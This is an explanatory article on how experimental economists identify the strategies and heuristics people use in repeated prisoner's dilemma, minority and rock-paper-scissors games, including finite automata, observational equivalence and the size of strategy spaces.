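# How experiments identify the heuristics people use in multi-round strategic games

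## Games played over many rounds, and what counts as a strategy or a heuristic

In game theory, a game is any situation in which what a person gets depends on other people's choices as well as their own. In a repeated game, the same people meet in the same situation many times, as when two firms set their prices every month or commuters choose every morning between the same two roads. Each player can react to what happened before. Economists and psychologists run such games for money in laboratories to learn what rules people use to choose their next move based on past events. These rules are hard to identify because experimenters can observe only choices, not strategies, as Romero and Rosokha (2023) point out in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

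Two games recur in this research. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, though each would earn more in any single round by defecting. In the minority game, an odd number of players each pick one of two sides, and those on the smaller side win. One play of either game is a round, and a complete repeated game against the same opponent or group is a supergame.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

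*Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2019) reports an experiment with the payoffs below. The entries are the points that "you" earn in one round. The reward for joint cooperation, R, was 32 in some sessions and 48 in others.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R (32 or 48) | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

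Participants saw the two choices labeled "1" and "2" rather than "cooperate" and "defect". Defecting earns more in the current round whatever the other player does. It earns 50 points instead of R if the other player cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the other player defects. But two players who both defect get only 25 each, while two who both cooperate get R each. When R is 32, players who take turns exploiting each other earn slightly less than players who both cooperate, 62 points each over two rounds instead of 64.

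In a repeated game, a player who defects now may face a partner who defects later. If both players know which round is last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, which weakens the threat of punishment in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Experimenters therefore keep the last round unknown by using a random draw after each round to determine whether the supergame, the full sequence of rounds, continues. The probability that it does, the continuation probability δ, is the same after every round. For δ = 1/2, Dal Bó and Fréchette told participants to imagine a four-sided die that ends the game on a 1 or a 2, and added that the chance of another round is the same in round 9 as in round 2. The average supergame lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is 2 rounds at δ = 1/2, 4 at δ = 3/4 and 10 at δ = 9/10.

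The method, which goes back to a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan, imitates an endless game by continuing after each round with probability δ. A player therefore reaches the second round with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. A player who cares only about the average number of points will weigh future rounds by these probabilities, just as players of an infinitely long game do in theory when they discount the future by a factor of δ per round.

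Suppose your partner will cooperate until you defect and then defect forever. Cooperating throughout is worth R/(1 − δ) on average, and defecting from now on is worth 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ ≥ (50 − R)/25, a threshold of 0.72 for R = 32 and 0.08 for R = 48. At δ = 1/2, cooperation can therefore be sustained with R = 48 but not with R = 32. In the opening phase of the experiment, participants at this δ cooperated in 62% of first rounds with R = 48 and 12% with R = 32. Being above the threshold does not guarantee high cooperation, since at δ = 3/4 and R = 32, just above it, the first-round rate was only 25%.

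A laboratory game cannot run forever, and participants may doubt the stated odds of another round. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, therefore trust comparisons between values of δ more than any exact value. They also collect evidence that random termination works reasonably well. Dal Bó had earlier asked participants how long they expected a supergame to last, and their average guesses were 1.96 and 3.81 rounds when the correct answers were 2 and 4. In games with a known end, cooperation always drops close to zero in the last round, and nothing similar happens under random termination. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory*, found that the standard method produced more cooperation than three alternatives.

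One of those alternatives gives researchers more behavior from which to infer rules. At δ = 1/2, half of all supergames end after one round and so contain no reactions to earlier play. Fréchette and Yuksel had participants play in blocks of rounds and told them only at the end of each block whether the game had already stopped. Rounds after the stopping point earned nothing, but the researchers could still observe what people did in them.

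### Histories, strategies and machines

A history is the record of choices in the rounds played so far. In the fourth round of a prisoner's dilemma, it consists of three pairs of choices. A strategy is a complete plan that selects an action, here "cooperate" or "defect", after every possible history, including histories that never occur. *Reputation and Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 2006) notes that even five rounds allow each player over two billion strategies. In most of this literature, a heuristic is a strategy that uses only a little of the history.

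A strategy is pure if it fixes each choice and mixed if it sets a probability for each choice. Romero and Rosokha give an example of a mixed strategy that cooperates with probability 90% in the first round, 93% after both players cooperated, 92% after both defected, 77% after the player cooperated and the other defected, and 72% after the reverse. To carry out such a strategy, the computer drew a whole number from 0 to 100 in every round and cooperated if the number was no higher than the chosen percentage.

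Six pure strategies appear often in research on the prisoner's dilemma. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect. The last four columns show what a player chooses after each possible outcome of the previous round, with the player's own move listed first.

| Strategy | Rule in words | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | Cooperate whatever happens | C | C | C | C | C |
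| Always Defect | Defect whatever happens | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-Tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other's last move | C | C | D | C | D |
| Suspicious Tit-for-Tat | Defect first, then copy the other's last move | D | C | D | C | D |
| Grim | Cooperate until someone defects, then defect for good | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | Cooperate first; repeat your move if the other cooperated, change it if the other defected | C | C | D | D | C |

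All six are memory-one strategies, meaning that each move depends only on the previous round. This is true even of Grim, which punishes a single defection for the rest of the game, because a player who has begun to punish also defected in the previous round and needs to remember only that move to continue. Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift differ only after both players have defected, when Win-Stay-Lose-Shift tries cooperation again and Grim keeps defecting.

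Researchers often write such strategies as finite automata, or Moore machines. An automaton has a small number of states, a choice attached to each state, a starting state, and instructions for moving between states after each round. Always Cooperate and Always Defect need one state each. Tit-for-Tat and Grim need two:

```
Tit-for-Tat
                    other defected
              ------------------------->
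  start --> [C]                        [D]
              <-------------------------
                    other cooperated

Grim
                    either player defected
  start --> [C] ----------------------> [D]
```

The letter in brackets is the player's choice in that state, and the machine stays in its current state when no arrow applies. Suppose the other player cooperates, defects, and then cooperates twice. Tit-for-Tat plays C, C, D, C over the four rounds, while Grim plays C, C, D, D because its machine has no arrow out of the second state. In the version in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, the player's own defection also moves the Grim machine to the second state, so a player who defects by mistake keeps defecting, just as if the other player had defected. Suspicious Tit-for-Tat is the Tit-for-Tat machine started in the right-hand state.

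The actions a person takes in a supergame may not reveal which of these machines the person is using. Suppose both players cooperated in all four rounds, so that each player's actions were C, C, C, C. Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Grim all produce that sequence. They differ only in what a person would have done if the other player had defected, say in round 2, and because nobody defected, the data don't show this. Players face the same problem as the experimenter, and Romero and Rosokha remark that someone who plays Tit-for-Tat cannot tell whether the opponent is following Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat or Grim.

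### The minority game

The physicists Challet and Zhang introduced the minority game in 1997 as a simpler version of a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur, in which 100 people decide every week whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only if at most 60 of them go. In the minority game, an odd number of players choose between two sides. Everyone on the smaller side earns one point and everyone else earns nothing. Drivers choosing between two roads face roughly this situation, as do traders in a crude model of a stock market, where sellers do well if most others are buying.

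An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Kets (2007), in *The minority game*, states that with 2k + 1 players, the condition for an equilibrium in pure strategies is that exactly k players choose one of the sides. With five players, that means a split of three against two. If four players chose red and one chose blue, any of the four could switch to blue and win in a minority of two. With three on red and two on blue, a red player who switched would make blue the majority and still lose. Five players have 20 such equilibria, since ten different pairs can form the minority and each pair can be on either side.

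None of these equilibria is likely to last. Linde (2012) observes in *Experimenting with new combinations of old ideas* that the three losers lose nothing by switching, and that the two winners, who can foresee this, may switch first. The players could take turns so that everyone wins equally often over many rounds, but this seems hard to arrange without talking.

In the only equilibrium where all players behave alike, each player chooses each side with probability 1/2. With five players, this makes all 32 combinations of choices equally likely. Twenty of them split the players three against two (62.5%), ten split them four against one (31.25%), and two put everyone on the same side, so that nobody wins (6.25%). A player wins when at most one of the other four has picked the same side, which happens in 5 cases out of 16. Over 100 rounds, each player therefore earns 31.25 points on average,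 compared with an average of 40 per player under any pure equilibrium. The pure equilibria give the group the highest possible total but leave three of the five players with zero, while randomising gives all five the same expected score.

A strategy in the minority game can again be a short table. With a memory of three rounds, there are eight possible sequences of winning sides, and the strategy names a side for each. The game has no rule that, like Tit-for-Tat, one might expect people to use before seeing any data. Kets stresses that whether a rule is reasonable depends entirely on the rules the others use, and that even a rule with no sensible interpretation will do well if it sends its user the opposite way from everyone else. In a related experiment on route choice by Selten and colleagues, some participants changed roads after a bad trip and others after a good one. Both habits can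 persist because each benefits from the other. An experimenter would therefore have much less basis for listing plausible rules in advance than in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Three things called a heuristic

Suppose a participant in a minority game changes sides whenever they lose twice in a row. A researcher who says this person "uses the heuristic of switching after two losses" could mean three different things.

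Saying that someone uses a strategy could mean that the rule fits their choices. Showing this requires a record of choices long and varied enough that rival rules would have produced a different record. Experimenters usually get it by direct response, in which participants choose round by round as the game unfolds, but the choices often vary too little. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an AI chatbot or, in one condition, another person, and estimated which strategies they used. When participants could send messages before every round, unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy against the chatbot (40%), and Tit-for-Tat was the most common against a human (also 40%). But people cooperated so much that few games left the cooperative path, so Anwar and Georgalos describe their estimates only as showing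 play "consistent with a strategy".

Saying that a participant follows a rule could also mean that the participant knows the rule and could state it. To establish this, a researcher needs the participant's own account. One way to get it is the strategy method, in which participants state in advance what they would do in each situation. In *Identifying level-$k$ reasoning in repeated games* (2026), for example, participants chose one of ten described strategies before each supergame. Dal Bó and Fréchette warn in their survey that people may not think in complete plans, may not know how to express what they do as a plan, and may behave differently once someone asks them for one. Even a clear statement can fail to match what a person does. Participants in Anwar and Georgalos's study almost always kept the promises to cooperate that they made in messages, but when their partner defected, they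 carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

Finally, the statement could be about the mental procedure that produced the choices. The person may count losses, lose patience after about two, or move because they expect the other losers to stay put. All of these lead to the same switches. Dal Bó and Fréchette "do not claim that humans form strategies in their head and then execute them", and treat strategies as a way of understanding how choices are related over time. A claim about the procedure needs other evidence, such as what information the person looked at before choosing, what they said while deciding, or what they expected the others to do. Even a strategy that matches every choice would not identify the procedure, because someone who always follows Tit-for-Tat may simply be copying the partner's last move, or may have worked out that a partner who goes unpunished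 will defect again.

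## Why observed choices do not reveal the rule behind them

Even the most modest of these claims, that a rule fits a person's choices, is hard to establish, because a single supergame puts the player in only a few of the situations that a strategy covers. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, a pure strategy names a choice for 63 situations, one for each sequence of moves the opponent could have made so far (1 in the first round, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on up to 32). The player meets only six of these situations, one per round, so the experimenter does not see what the player would have done in the other 57. Two strategies that agree on those six situations produce the same choices, and economists call them observationally equivalent.

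Two strategies can produce the same choices against one opponent but different choices against another, so experimenters can try to tell them apart by varying how the opponent plays.

### Six rounds against one opponent

Suppose the opponent plays C, C, D, C, D, C. Four of the strategies from the previous section respond as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
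| Opponent | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Always Cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-Tat | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | C | C | C | D | D | C |

The four strategies produce the same choices in the first three rounds because the opponent first defects in round 3 and a player can't react before round 4. If the opponent had never defected, playing more rounds would not have helped to tell the strategies apart.

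In round 4, Always Cooperate ignores the opponent's defection, and the other three strategies punish it by defecting. The opponent cooperates in that round, so Tit-for-Tat returns to cooperation in round 5, while Grim keeps defecting. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift also keeps defecting, because its rule is to repeat any move that the other player met with cooperation, so its choices still match Grim's. The opponent defects in round 5, so a player using either Grim or Win-Stay-Lose-Shift ends that round in mutual defection. In round 6, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift returns to cooperation, while Grim keeps defecting. Because the two differ only after mutual defection, a record without it cannot separate them, however long it is.

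A player's own strategy also limits what an experimenter can learn. Someone who plays Tit-for-Tat against this opponent never reaches mutual defection, because the opponent cooperates in rounds 4 and 6, the only two rounds in which Tit-for-Tat defects. A person who cooperated after mutual defection but otherwise followed Tit-for-Tat would make the same choices.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber considered twenty strategies in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, and several of them fit the records above as well as the four already discussed. Tit-for-2-Tats defects only after the opponent has defected twice in a row. This opponent never does, so Tit-for-2-Tats makes the same choices as Always Cooperate. 2-Tits-for-1-Tat defects if the opponent defected in either of the last two rounds, and it produces the same six choices as Grim. It would cooperate again after the opponent cooperated twice in a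 row, but this opponent does not do so after round 3. Another strategy, T2, responds to any defection with exactly two defections and then cooperates again, so here it matches Win-Stay-Lose-Shift.

### New partners and random errors

A player sees only one sequence of moves from each opponent, so experimenters usually have each participant play many supergames with different partners. Fudenberg and colleagues recruited 384 people at Harvard, who each played between about 8 and 12 supergames on average, depending on the version of the game. The supergames lasted about eight rounds, because the researchers set the continuation probability at 7/8 to make them long enough to show how far back people look. They also split each session into two halves that played only against each other, in an order that ensured nobody met the same partner twice or met someone who had played one of their earlier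 partners. Participants therefore had no reason to treat a partner well to influence people they would meet later.

Combining several supergames requires assuming that the person followed the same strategy in all of them. People learn during a session, so Fudenberg and colleagues concentrated on the last four supergames. They got similar results when they allowed each participant to pick a new strategy for every supergame.

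Giving participants new partners does not help reveal their rules if everybody cooperates. This was a problem in Anwar and Georgalos's games with the chatbot, where players seldom departed from mutual cooperation. Fudenberg and colleagues addressed it by having the computer reverse some choices at random. In most sessions, it reversed each intended choice with probability 1/8; in some control sessions, the probability was 1/16 or zero. Participants learned when the computer had reversed their own choice, but saw only their partner's final move. The researchers recorded both the intended choices and the final moves.

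Two players who would never defect first cooperate for all eight rounds if there are no errors. With an error rate of 1/8, the chance that all sixteen of their choices go through as intended is (7/8)¹⁶, or about 12%, so nearly nine in ten of their game histories contain at least one defection.

Some pairs of strategies stay almost equivalent even then. A version of Grim that defects in the first round triggers its own punishment and then defects forever, just like Always Defect. The two behave differently only if the computer turns that first defection into cooperation and the partner also cooperates. Fudenberg and colleagues had too few such cases per person to tell the two apart, so they left the Grim version out of their analysis.

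The errors also changed how people played. In the noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, participants cooperated 63–77% of the time in the round after the partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. Many participants said afterwards that they gave the partner the benefit of the doubt because a first defection might have been an accident. Adding errors lets an experimenter see far more of a person's plan for a game with errors, but the same person may follow a harsher plan when every defection must be deliberate.

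### Programmed opponents

An experimenter can also control the opponent. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, Brockbank and Vul (2024) did this with rock, paper, scissors. Against someone who picks at random, every strategy wins a third of the rounds on average, so a participant who reliably wins more must be benefiting from some pattern in the opponent's moves. If the opponent is a bot, the experimenter knows the pattern. In the study, 411 people each played 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. They gained 3 points for a win, lost 1 for a loss and got none for a tie. They knew only that the opponent would stay the same.

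Seven of the bots followed a fixed pattern in 90% of rounds and played each of the other two moves 5% of the time. The patterns differed in how much of the past a participant had to consider to predict the next move.

| What the bot's next move depended on | Number of bots | Participants' average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One move from the previous round, either its own or the participant's | 4 | 59.1–66.5% |
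| Its own previous move and whether it won, lost or tied | 2 | 39.7% and 41.3% |
| The same, plus how it had changed its move the round before | 1 | 34.1% |

A participant who had fully worked out any of these patterns could have won about 90% of rounds. People quickly learned to beat the four simplest bots, but did no better than chance against the most complex one. One of the simple bots, for example, usually played the move that would beat its own last move, so it cycled through rock, paper and scissors.

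The average win rate against the two bots in the middle can mislead, because a rate of 40% could mean that participants understood the whole pattern vaguely or part of it well. Brockbank and Vul sorted the last 100 rounds by the outcome of the previous round and found that participants beat these bots more often than chance only after ties, so they had learned just one part of the pattern.

The other eight bots each looked for one kind of regularity in the participant's moves, used it to predict the next move and played whatever would beat that. The simplest bots counted how often a participant's move matched, beat or lost to a move from the previous round. One used the participant's own last move for this comparison and another used the bot's last move. Both lost more rounds than they won, and 17 of 21 participants finished ahead of the first and 22 of 26 ahead of the second. The most complex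 bots kept 27 separate counts, for instance of what a participant chose after each combination of their own last two moves, and beat most people. Participants could avoid or disguise simple regularities in their play but not complicated ones. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, later fitted computer programs to the same choices.

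An experimenter who knows the bot's pattern does not necessarily know what rule a winning participant used. Brockbank and Vul left out some bots for this reason. If a bot usually plays the move that loses to the participant's last move, anyone who plays rock every time will beat it without noticing a pattern. Some ambiguity remains with the bots they kept. Against the bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, one participant might predict its next move each round and counter it, while another cycles in the same direction, one step ahead. Both make the same choices as long as the bot keeps to its pattern. When the bot randomly departs from it, the cycling participant falls out of step while the predicting one adjusts. The 10% of moves that are off-pattern therefore help distinguish the two rules, much as the errors do in the prisoner's dilemma.

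Players can also beat a bot without reasoning about it. Brockbank and Vul simulated 1,000 players against the bot that measured steps from its own last move. Each simulated player always made the same kind of step from their own last move, such as switching to the move that beats it. About 36% of them finished well ahead, by roughly one net win every five rounds, about 10% lost every round, and most of the others broke even. Such a habit could therefore explain some of the human winners, but it can't explain the success of 22 people out of 26 unless people dropped the habit when it failed.

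Two descriptions of a rule can predict the same choices against every opponent. Suppose a player wins with rock against scissors and then switches to paper. The player may be choosing the move that beats their own last move, or the move that loses to the opponent's last move. After a win these are always the same move. Dyson (2019), in *Behavioural Isomorphism, Cognitive Economy and Recursive Thought in Non-Transitive Game Strategy*, calls this kind of overlap behavioural isomorphism. Game theory treats the two descriptions as a single strategy, but they require the player to remember different things, and choices alone cannot show which one the player had in mind.

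### Asking what people would do if the round were the last

The same choices can also come from different motives. Two people might both cooperate until the same round near the end of a game and then stop. One cooperated only to keep the partner cooperating, and had no reason to continue once too few rounds remained to benefit from it. The other was glad to return cooperation in any round but stopped because they expected the partner to stop.

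Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, distinguished these two people by changing what participants had to decide. In their prisoner's dilemma, one player moved before the other. Mutual cooperation paid 22 points each and mutual defection 15, while a lone defector got 33 and the lone cooperator 10. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.60. By the reasoning in the previous section, purely self-interested players need a continuation probability of at least (33 − 22)/(33 − 15), or about 0.61, to sustain cooperation. Reuben and Suetens chose a probability just below that to reproduce the motives at work in games with a known end, where cooperation is not an equilibrium either.

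Players chose without knowing whether the current round was the last. The first mover gave one choice in case the game continued and another in case it ended. The second mover gave four, one for each combination of the first mover's choice and whether the game ended. The computer then announced which case applied and carried out the matching choices. A second mover deciding what to do if the first mover cooperates and the round is the last doesn't have to guess what the partner will do, so expectations about the partner can't explain the choice. If that person cooperates when the game continues but defects in the last round, the prospect of future rounds must have been the reason for cooperating.

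The table shows the share of second movers' answers that followed each of the four patterns Reuben and Suetens named. The remaining 13% followed some other pattern.

| Pattern | Game continues, first mover cooperates | Game continues, first mover defects | Last round, first mover cooperates | Last round, first mover defects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | D | D | D | D | 44% |
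| Reputation building | C | D | D | D | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | C | D | C | D | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | C | C | C | C | 5% |

Most of the second movers' cooperation was strategic. Reputation building accounted for 57% of their cooperative choices, strong reciprocity for 14% and unconditional cooperation for 17%. These shares come from only 30 second movers, each of whom played a single supergame of 2.73 rounds on average. The other two thirds of the 180 participants were split into two control groups. Participants in both knew before choosing whether the round was the last, and in one of the groups the second mover also saw the first mover's choice before responding. Mutual cooperation made up 16% to 19% of outcomes in all three groups. Reuben and Suetens found no significant differences, but with 30 pairs per group they could have missed a moderate one.

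The design also made it possible to separate the causes of the drop in cooperation at the end of a game. Cooperation was 33 percentage points lower in last rounds than in continuing ones. About 19 of those points came from first movers who stopped cooperating because they expected second movers to defect. About 14 came from second movers who had been cooperating strategically. Less than one point came from second movers who would have returned cooperation but faced a first mover who defected.

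Reuben and Suetens did not ask for complete plans covering the whole supergame, which "could require an infinite number of questions". After a partner defects, a reputation builder may punish once, like a Tit-for-Tat player, or for good, like a Grim player, but would give the same four answers in that round either way. The method is therefore far better at identifying why people cooperate than how much of the past they use. For first movers it doesn't identify the motive either, because their choices still depend on what they expect the second mover to do.

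### When participants have to infer the strategy

Players have to work out their partners' strategies from the same limited evidence that experimenters have. Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013), in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, studied how people do this by giving 46 participants nine records of ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. For each record, participants used a computer to draw a finite automaton representing the strategy most likely to have produced one player's choices. They could test an automaton against the record as often as they liked. Cusson and Engle-Warnick limited each automaton to five states because an automaton with ten states, one for each round, can reproduce any ten choices without responding to the other player.

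People did well when the record of play came from a very simple strategy. Forty people identified Always Cooperate when a player cooperated in every round against a partner who sometimes defected, and 39 identified Always Defect when a player never cooperated. About half identified Tit-for-Tat when it was the only one of the researchers' seven candidate strategies that fitted the record.

Three other records each fitted two or more of the candidates perfectly. Some candidates were counting strategies, which cooperate for a set number of rounds and then defect for good, whatever the partner does.

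| Strategies that fitted the record | Drew Grim | Drew Tit-for-Tat | Drew a counting strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim, counting | 23 | did not fit | 4 |
| Grim, Tit-for-Tat, counting | 21 | 11 | 1 |
| Grim, Tit-for-Tat | 18 | 12 | did not fit |

The strategies that fitted a record all fitted it equally well, so any preference among them came from the participants. When a player began to defect after the partner had defected, participants overwhelmingly took it as punishment rather than coincidence. The gap between Grim and Tit-for-Tat in the last row is not statistically significant. Twelve participants drew Grim even for a record that only the counting strategy fitted. In that record, the player began defecting in the same round as the partner, too early to be reacting. The payment scheme may have strengthened the tendency to see punishment, because it rewarded participants for drawing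 whatever they thought others would find obvious. They earned $2 for each round their machine matched in one randomly chosen record, plus $5 if the machine was identical to someone else's in the room.

Another record contained one choice that none of the candidate strategies could explain. A person who treated that choice as a mistake could have drawn Grim or Tit-for-Tat, each of which fit the other nine rounds. Seven people drew Grim and six drew Tit-for-Tat. Most of the others drew larger machines, averaging about four states, which Cusson and Engle-Warnick interpret as an attempt to fit the unexplained choice too.

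## How quickly the set of possible strategies grows

Cusson and Engle-Warnick let participants draw automata with up to five states. Even with that limit, there are 312.5 million ways to draw a five-state machine that responds only to the other player's moves. The number of candidate rules depends on what information a rule can use.

### Counting by memory

Suppose a strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can depend on everything both players did in the last n rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so once n rounds have passed there are 4ⁿ possible recent histories. The strategy also needs a choice for each situation in the opening rounds, with one situation in round 1, four in round 2, and so on. The total is 1 + 4 + … + 4ⁿ = (4ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/3 situations. A pure strategy either cooperates or defects in each situation, so each extra situation doubles the number of strategies. A memory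 of one round gives five situations and 2⁵ = 32 strategies. *Network Structures between Strategies in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma Games* (2014) lists all 32.

In the usual version of the minority game, a strategy specifies which side to choose after each of the 2^M possible sequences of the last M winning sides, so there are 2^(2^M) strategies (Andersen and de Peretti, 2020, *Heuristics in experiments with infinitely large strategy spaces*).

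| Rounds remembered | Situations, prisoner's dilemma | Pure strategies, prisoner's dilemma | Pure strategies, minority game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 32 | 4 |
| 2 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 16 |
| 3 | 85 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 256 |
| 4 | 341 | 4.5 × 10¹⁰² | 65,536 |
| 5 | 1,365 | 8 × 10⁴¹⁰ | 4.3 billion |

The minority-game numbers are smaller because they leave out the player's own past choices and the opening rounds. Real players may also notice more than which side won. Linde found that many participants based their choices on more detail than whether they had won or lost, and that many randomised, so their rules lay outside the set that earlier simulations had used. If five players can see how many people chose red, each round has six possible outcomes instead of two. A player who remembers three rounds then has 2²¹⁶ possible pure strategies, or about 10⁶⁵, instead of 256.

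Published counts of the possible strategies in the prisoner's dilemma differ because researchers treat the opening rounds differently. For a memory of two rounds, *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) counts 65,536 strategies by ignoring the opening, while *Intelligent tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma game* (2008) counts 262,144 by adding one fixed choice for each of the first two rounds. Leaving out the opening makes sense for endless simulated games, where the first moves hardly affect the average score, but not for laboratory games with a continuation probability of 1/2, where the first two rounds make up most of the play.

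Counting only rules that ignore the player's own moves keeps the set small enough to test every pair when the rules remember three rounds. *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Complete Memory-Size-Three Strategies* (2011) covers all 32,768 of these rules, and playing each one against itself and every other takes about 537 million games. With a memory of four rounds there are over two billion rules, and storing the results for every pair would take more than an exabyte.

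If a strategy can depend on the whole history of a game with no fixed end, the set of possible strategies is uncountable, meaning that no list, even an endless one, can contain them all. If the possible histories are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, then for any numbered list of strategies there is a strategy that, after history k, does the opposite of what the k-th strategy on the list does. It differs from every strategy on the list, so the list is incomplete. Finite automata can all be put on an endless list, starting with the one-state machines and then the two-state ones, so most strategies correspond to no finite automaton. According to *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026), the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed automata as models of strategies in 1981 because no physical device has the infinite memory that many other strategies require.

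Mixed strategies are uncountable even with a memory of one round, because each of the five probabilities can be any number from 0 to 1. Rounding each probability to a whole percentage still leaves 101⁵ strategies, or about 10.5 billion.

### Counting by states

There are 2ⁿ × n²ⁿ automata with n states and a fixed starting state. Each state has one of two choices attached, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. Each state also has two arrows, one for each move the other player can make, and each of the 2n arrows can lead to any of the n states, which gives n²ⁿ combinations. The total is 2 automata with one state, 64 with two, 5,832 with three, about a million with four and 312.5 million with five.

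Many of these machines describe the same strategy. Of the 64 two-state machines, 32 have the same choice in both states, so the machine always cooperates or always defects wherever its arrows lead. In another 8, both arrows from the starting state lead back to it, so the machine never reaches the other state. Those 40 machines describe only two strategies, Always Cooperate and Always Defect. The remaining 24 each describe a different strategy, which makes 26 strategies in total.

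If players never make mistakes, removing duplicates from the 32 memory-one strategies leaves the same 26. Someone who cooperates first and keeps cooperating whatever the other player does never uses the part of their plan that covers what to do after their own defection, so the four plans that differ only in that part produce the same play. The four plans that always defect also produce the same play as one another. With three or more states, duplicates also arise because swapping the names of two states other than the starting one gives a different drawing of the same strategy. The 5,832 three-state machines describe only 1,054 different strategies, which is still about 40 times as many as with two states.

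### What the numbers make difficult

No participant can compare so many rules before choosing one. Going through the memory-two strategies for the prisoner's dilemma at one per second would take 24 days. Andersen and de Peretti infer that people restrict themselves to a few simple cases. This makes the experimenter's task easier, because people probably use far fewer rules than are possible, but the experimenter still has to find out which ones.

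The data also cover few situations. Participants in the experiments by Fudenberg and colleagues each made roughly 60 to 100 choices, while a memory-three strategy covers 85 situations. Those choices are spread unevenly, because a pair that cooperates meets the same history again and again. Each situation a participant never meets doubles the number of pure strategies that fit their choices. If a person meets 40 of the 85 situations and always makes the same choice in each, 2⁴⁵ memory-three strategies, or about 35 trillion, fit perfectly. According to Linde, ordinary minority-game experiments cannot show which strategies people use because the strategy space is too large and the rounds are too few. Linde had participants program their strategies instead.

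The analyst must choose which strategies to compare with the data. Picking them at random doesn't work because, as *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023) points out, a random draw from a long-memory set almost never produces a short-memory rule. If we ignore opening moves, only 16 of the 2⁶⁴ memory-three strategies are memory-one strategies, so the chance of drawing one is about one in 10¹⁸. Keeping only strategies that earn well leaves too many. The simulation in *Intelligent tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma game* repeatedly removed poor performers from the 262,144 memory-two strategies until it could remove no more, and about 13,000 (5%) survived.

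Analysts therefore use judgement to choose which strategies to test, and the best-fitting one can still be wrong. In *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, Hudja and Woods (2025) studied a task in which people repeatedly choose between options with unknown payoffs. Two of the commonly suggested strategies best fitted an overwhelming majority of participants. These were a probabilistic form of Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and reinforcement learning, which gradually favours options that have paid well. But participants also violated assumptions behind these models.

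Longer games and programmed opponents let analysts observe a person's choices in more situations, but they do not help if the analyst's list of possible rules omits the one the person follows.

### Ways of cutting the set down

The simplest restriction is a limit on memory, but it excludes some rules that are easy to follow. For example, a player might tolerate one defection and defect for good after the second. This rule needs three states, but any limit on memory excludes it, because the first defection may have happened any number of rounds earlier. An analyst who assumes a memory of one round will see this player cooperate after being exploited once and defect after being exploited again, and may well conclude that the player randomises or makes mistakes.

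A limit on the number of states allows that rule but excludes strategies that count many rounds. Cooperating for eight rounds and then defecting permanently takes nine states, though the plan fits in one sentence. A five-state limit like the one Cusson and Engle-Warnick used would exclude it.

An experimenter can also have participants choose from a menu of strategies. *Identifying level-$k$ reasoning in repeated games* offered ten, including Tit-for-Tat, Grim and a version of Grim that starts punishing only after two defections in a row. The conditional rules on this menu depend only on what the other player did, so participants could not choose Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, which also depends on the player's own last move. A menu may also suggest rules that a participant would never have thought of. To avoid both problems, Romero and Rosokha (2017) let people build strategies with minimal restrictions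 in games with a continuation probability of 0.95, which last 20 rounds on average. Romero and Rosokha (2023) propose basing the analyst's list on strategies that participants build.

A rule with one free parameter can describe a family of strategies. Suppose a player responds to a defection by defecting for k rounds and then cooperates again. With k = 0 this is Always Cooperate, with k = 2 it is the T2 strategy from the previous section, and as k grows without limit it becomes Grim. The analyst estimates k instead of testing each strategy separately, but often cannot tell long punishments apart. A player with k = 3 and a Grim player first differ four rounds after the defection, and at a continuation probability of 3/4 the game lasts that long only 32% of the time. An estimate of k also doesn't capture features that the family holds fixed, such as how many defections trigger a punishment.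 A player who punishes briefly with some partners and forever with others could get a moderate estimate of k that fits neither behavior.

### Automata in models of learning

Restricting the set also lets researchers model how people learn. In a standard belief-learning model, a player uses the opponent's past moves to estimate how likely each move is next, then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a player always defects. A player who learns about the opponent's *strategy* can work out that cooperation earns more against Tit-for-Tat.

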